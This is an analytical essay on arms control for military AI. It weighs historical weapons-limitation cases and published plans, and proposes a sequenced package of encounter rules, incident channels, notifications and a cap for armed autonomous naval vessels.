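A package gives governments more to announce than a single rule does, so it is easy to miss that an agreement has had little effect. Suppose that warships and foreign uncrewed vessels have 100 dangerous encounters a year in some sea, and that the members of a new package account for 60 of them. Members follow the rules 80 per cent of the time, and following them prevents half of the encounters, so the total falls by 24, to 76. But the rules make navies feel safer, so they all send out more vessels, which raises the number of encounters by 30 per cent. The total is then about 99, almost the same as before the agreement, even though captains mostly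 comply. A package could also have little effect if states switch to weapons it does not restrict, or if it only commits them to what they already do.

### What past cases suggest

In CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian law to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. They build on work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both rank a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether states will limit it. Scharre and Lamberth judge success by compliance rather than reduced harm, and count an attempt as successful if it restrained what states did, even partly or for a time.

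The study's summary table has 44 entries and rates only six as outright failures. This overstates the success of arms control, because states never try to limit most weapons, and the table counts a ban on weapons on the moon as much as the ban on chemical weapons. The outcome ratings are also the study's own judgments, and it includes no statistical test. Its conditions for success are useful as a list of questions to ask about a proposed limit, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that the limit will work.

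States want to limit a weapon when its perceived horror outweighs its military value, but military value usually prevails. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet of the two, most nuclear-armed states have agreed to give up only chemical weapons. Even a limit that states want may not be feasible. States have to know what it forbids, their forces must be able to comply in practice, and each side needs some way to see what the others do. A limit is also more likely to succeed if it depends on fewer states.

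An agreement's legal status seems to matter little to its success. In wartime, armies hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

The ban on blinding lasers meets most of these conditions. It forbids only lasers designed to blind permanently, so armies could keep lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The rule depends on a weapon's purpose rather than its power, and new technology could soon have made a power limit irrelevant. The ban has held without an inspection system. Enough governments thought blinding a soldier was worse than killing one, though it is not obvious why, and the weapon was not valuable enough to make them hesitate to ban it.

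The rules for submarines failed because a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship, as prize law required, exposed itself to attack. Britain made the problem worse by arming merchant ships and telling their captains to ram surfaced submarines. Germany alternated between attack and restraint until January 1917, when it declared unrestricted submarine warfare. The treaties of 1930 and 1936 nevertheless repeated the same rules. On the day Britain entered the war in 1939, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow them, but within weeks Germany was making exceptions. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

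### What single-weapon conditions leave out

Whether submarines could comply also depended on whether merchant ships were armed. In January 1916 the United States asked the warring powers for restraint both in submarine attacks and in arming merchant ships. The two measures together might have worked where the submarine rule alone could not, because a submarine could risk warning a ship that would neither shoot nor ram it. By 1939 even both measures would not have been enough, because an unarmed ship could radio the submarine's position to British warships.

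The other conditions also change when measures interact. For example, the value of a weapon depends on what else the package allows. Armies could accept a ban on blinding lasers partly because they kept dazzling ones, and a package that banned both would have required them to give up much more.

The number of states needed is also harder to judge for a package. Suppose ten navies operate in a region. Eight accept common rules for encounters, seven exchange notices and six accept a cap on armed vessels. Each measure has a majority, but anywhere from one to six navies could be taking part in all three.

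One measure can also protect another from the effects of accidents. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany tried to confine their bombing of each other to military targets. In August 1940, German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the Blitz followed. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that rules are harder to maintain when forces can break them by accident. An incident channel is meant to let states explain such mistakes, although Britain might not have believed Germany's explanation in the middle of a war. In peacetime, a limit paired with a channel should survive some accidents that would otherwise end it.

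Reciprocity also works differently in a package. Under a single rule, a state's obvious response to a breach is to breach the same rule. With several measures, it can respond to a breach of a cap on armed boats by withholding notices of its exercises. That is safer than sending more armed boats, but it leaves the other side less informed at a tense moment.

### Published plans for a whole package

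*Responsible by Design* (2025) sets out the most detailed order of steps. It comes from GC REAIM, an expert commission that the Dutch government launched at the first REAIM summit. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, proposes a "minimal international cooperation package" for all states, including those that only buy military AI. Chang (2025), in *Taming the Terminator*, combines targeted bans with voluntary standards and national law.

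| Plan | Components | Order | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GC REAIM | National strategies and testing standards, a permanent dialogue, an expert network that records AI incidents, a binding incidents agreement, and a framework convention or voluntary framework | From basic to ambitious | All states, with companies and civil society in the dialogue |
| Argüello | Eight practical elements, including shared terms, checks on suppliers, incident channels, joint exercises and safe retirement of old systems | Practices that reveal little come first | All states, whatever their level of technology |
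| Chang | Targeted bans, non-binding technical standards and national rules | Step by step | Varies, since one state can adopt national rules alone |

The commission places its incidents agreement after the dialogue and the expert network, although navies could agree on distances and signals without either. It cites the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a precedent, but the United States and the Soviet Union needed no such institutions to conclude it. The commission also wants states to agree "at a legally binding level" that humans will authorise any use of nuclear weapons. Yet it accepts national policy declarations as one way of doing so, and a government could withdraw its declaration at any time.

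Argüello aims for predictability between states that do not trust one another, and argues that "the worst time to build communication channels is during a crisis". The package does not limit any weapon, though states could use its exercises to explore which uses they might want to forbid. States would also learn to evaluate and supervise AI systems before getting help to obtain sensitive ones, which would reduce the danger that capacity-building simply makes an army stronger.

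Chang's mixture suits a field in which some uses are far more dangerous than others. A ban on autonomous control of nuclear weapons can be absolute, while standards for testing or for the design of operators' screens will need frequent revision. A country can adopt national rules without a foreign partner, but they do little to reassure a rival that cannot see whether anyone follows them.

Two other works consider AI alongside other emerging technologies. The Arms Control Association's *Arms Control Tomorrow* offers a tool kit for six emerging military capabilities. The kit includes multitrack diplomacy, in which official and unofficial talks run side by side. Péczeli (2024) argues that arms control should manage competition in emerging technologies rather than limit their development. Negotiators who took this advice would regulate how armed forces deploy and use AI but would not restrict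 research.

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether. If they are right about how much power AI could give a state, Lamberth and Scharre's conditions also suggest that limits will be hard to achieve. But high military value gives a state little reason not to tell a rival's navy where a test will take place.

Neither the commission's five steps nor Argüello's package includes a rule for states that do not join. Both plans aim to include every state, but if a measure can start only once every state has joined, any one of them can block it by staying out. Naval negotiators handled this problem better in 1936, after Japan had walked out of their talks. Britain, France and the United States set limits among themselves and added an "escalator clause" that would raise those limits if Japan did not sign.

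### A design for armed autonomous vessels

A complete ban on armed autonomous vessels looks unlikely because navies do not yet know how valuable such vessels will be, and few people find them especially horrible. A rule on how close they may come to other ships is more promising. It is clear and observable, and only the navies that encounter each other at sea need to accept it. Its weakness is that a software fault could cause a vessel to break it.

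The following design has six components.

| Component | Content | What it needs first | In a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Agreed words and signals for crewed, remotely piloted, autonomous and armed vessels | Nothing | Remains in use |
| Incident channel | Named duty officers who may answer without asking a superior | Nothing, though shared terms make it faster | Must survive |
| Encounter rules | Uncrewed vessels stay two nautical miles from foreign warships, and crewed ships do not ram, block or jam them | Shared terms | Must survive |
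| Notification | Dates and areas of exercises, and later a register of armed uncrewed vessels | Shared terms, and the channel for corrections | Exercise notices should survive, but the register may lapse |
| Limit | At most 20 armed uncrewed vessels per navy in a disputed area | Shared terms, the register and a year of practice in counting | May lapse |
| Review | A yearly meeting on incidents, new types of vessel and the level of the cap | Records from the channel and the notices | Can pause |

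In the longest chain of dependence, the limit requires the register, and the register requires shared terms. The incident channel is not part of this chain and can begin at once, as can plain-language notices of exercises. Encounter rules can begin once the two sides have agreed on a few terms. These rules should cover all uncrewed vessels, as the CNAS workshop proposed.

The ban on ramming, blocking and jamming comes from the submarine case. If only the uncrewed vessel had to keep its distance, a crewed warship could force it out of an area just by sailing towards it, and the uncrewed vessel's owner would soon instruct it to stop giving way.

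Notification makes the limit much easier to check. Suppose a navy keeps 25 armed vessels in an area where the cap is 20, and foreign patrols have an 80 per cent chance of spotting each vessel on a given day. On average they will count 20, which is within the cap. But if the navy has registered 20 hull numbers, the patrols have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of spotting at least one of the five unregistered vessels, which would reveal the breach. The navy could paint the same number on two vessels, but it would have to make sure that nobody saw both at once.

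This limit does not require a human to approve each attack, because outsiders could not check whether a human had done so. The two governments could declare human approval as a norm now, but neither should rely on it to reduce its defences until inspectors can verify software without learning a navy's secrets.

A navy that buys its vessels abroad also needs to know who controls updates and remote access, which is one of the questions Argüello wants buyers to ask. If the manufacturer can change the software remotely, the vessels may start to approach foreign ships more closely without the navy knowing why. The purchase contract should therefore require notice of every update and let the navy test it first. An agreement between rivals would not include this check on suppliers, but a small navy might be unable to keep the encounter rules without it.

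In a crisis, the channel and the encounter rules should stay in force whatever happens to the cap. If either the register or the cap ends, the other should end too, since a navy that has left the cap would otherwise keep receiving a list of its rival's vessels. Even the channel and the encounter rules will probably not last far into a war, when navies will hide their vessels and jam each other's signals.

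### Confidence first, limits first or everything together

Each sequence has a precedent. In Europe, states agreed to give notice of military exercises years before they agreed to limit tanks and aircraft. Governments adopted the ban on blinding lasers before any army had fielded such weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two separate agreements together, the Incidents at Sea Agreement and SALT I.

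To compare the orders in which states could agree on measures for autonomous vessels, suppose that the confidence-building measures are worth 3 points a year and the limit 5. The measures take a year to set up and the limit takes three years to negotiate, with talks starting immediately in every case. The table shows the value over ten years. The probabilities are guesses, based on the assumptions that a single bargain makes a limit more likely because each side can trade for it, and that limits are hardest to agree on when negotiated alone.

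| Order | Years with confidence-building measures | Chance of a limit, in force for seven years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence first | 9 | 40% | 27 + 14 = 41 |
| All together | 7 | 50% | 21 + 17.5 = 38.5 |
| Limits first | 6 | 30% | 18 + 10.5 = 28.5 |

Confidence first comes out ahead because it brings some benefit early and keeps it even if the limit fails. Its lead over the single bargain is small, however, and depends on early measures not weakening the demand for a limit, as supporters of a treaty fear they would. If the chance of a limit fell below about 33 per cent, the single bargain would be better. But the figure for the single bargain assumes that governments would salvage the confidence-building measures if the limit failed. If they lost everything, the single bargain's value would drop to 28.

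Starting with limits works better when nobody has the weapon yet. Lamberth and Scharre point out that armed forces find it easier to give up something they do not already rely on. But a ban is also harder to write at that stage, and Germany got around the 1899 gas ban by using canisters. For vessels that navies have begun to deploy, the advantage of acting early shrinks every year, so waiting for confidence to grow before discussing a cap makes the cap harder to agree on.

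For this design, the best course is to put the channel, the notices and the encounter rules into force as each is ready, and to open talks on the cap at the same time, with a fixed date for a decision. Three years may well be optimistic. CNAS lists 17 different years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading powers met to discuss arms control, and many of the rules they adopted did not hold in wartime.

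### Two navies or many

Lamberth and Scharre's conditions favour starting with few states. The Cold War treaties seem to support this, since the United States and the Soviet Union could agree on complicated rules between themselves. How much two navies can achieve alone depends on which results one counts.

In a hypothetical sea with 120 uncrewed vessels, two large navies have 40 each and eight small ones have 5 each. The large navies own two-thirds of the vessels, but if vessels meet at random, only 29 per cent of meetings between different navies are between those two. An agreement between them would therefore leave most meetings without rules. But if a meeting between the large navies is ten times as dangerous as any other, such meetings account for 80 per cent of the total danger. Rivals also shadow each other on purpose, which would raise both percentages.

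The two large navies should therefore begin with the channel and the encounter rules, because they can remove most of the danger without waiting for others. Many navies should adopt the shared terms early, so that they do not misread one another's signals. Small navies will need help with testing and contracts before they can join the other measures. A ban on exporting armed vessels would need all the main sellers to take part, even if few navies joined at first.

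Starting small carries a risk, because agreements between two powers can break down over states that never joined. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty over concern about missiles from North Korea and Iran. Russia began complaining in 2007 that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles did not restrict China, and later broke the treaty. A cap on autonomous vessels between two navies would face the same pressure once another navy built a large fleet of them.

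An escalator clause could help with this. If a non-member stationed more than 20 armed vessels in the area, each member could match that number after giving notice, and the rest of the agreement would stay in force. The encounter rules need no such exception, because members can keep their distance from every foreign warship and publish their exercise notices as ordinary warnings to shipping, whether or not the other ship's government has signed the agreement.
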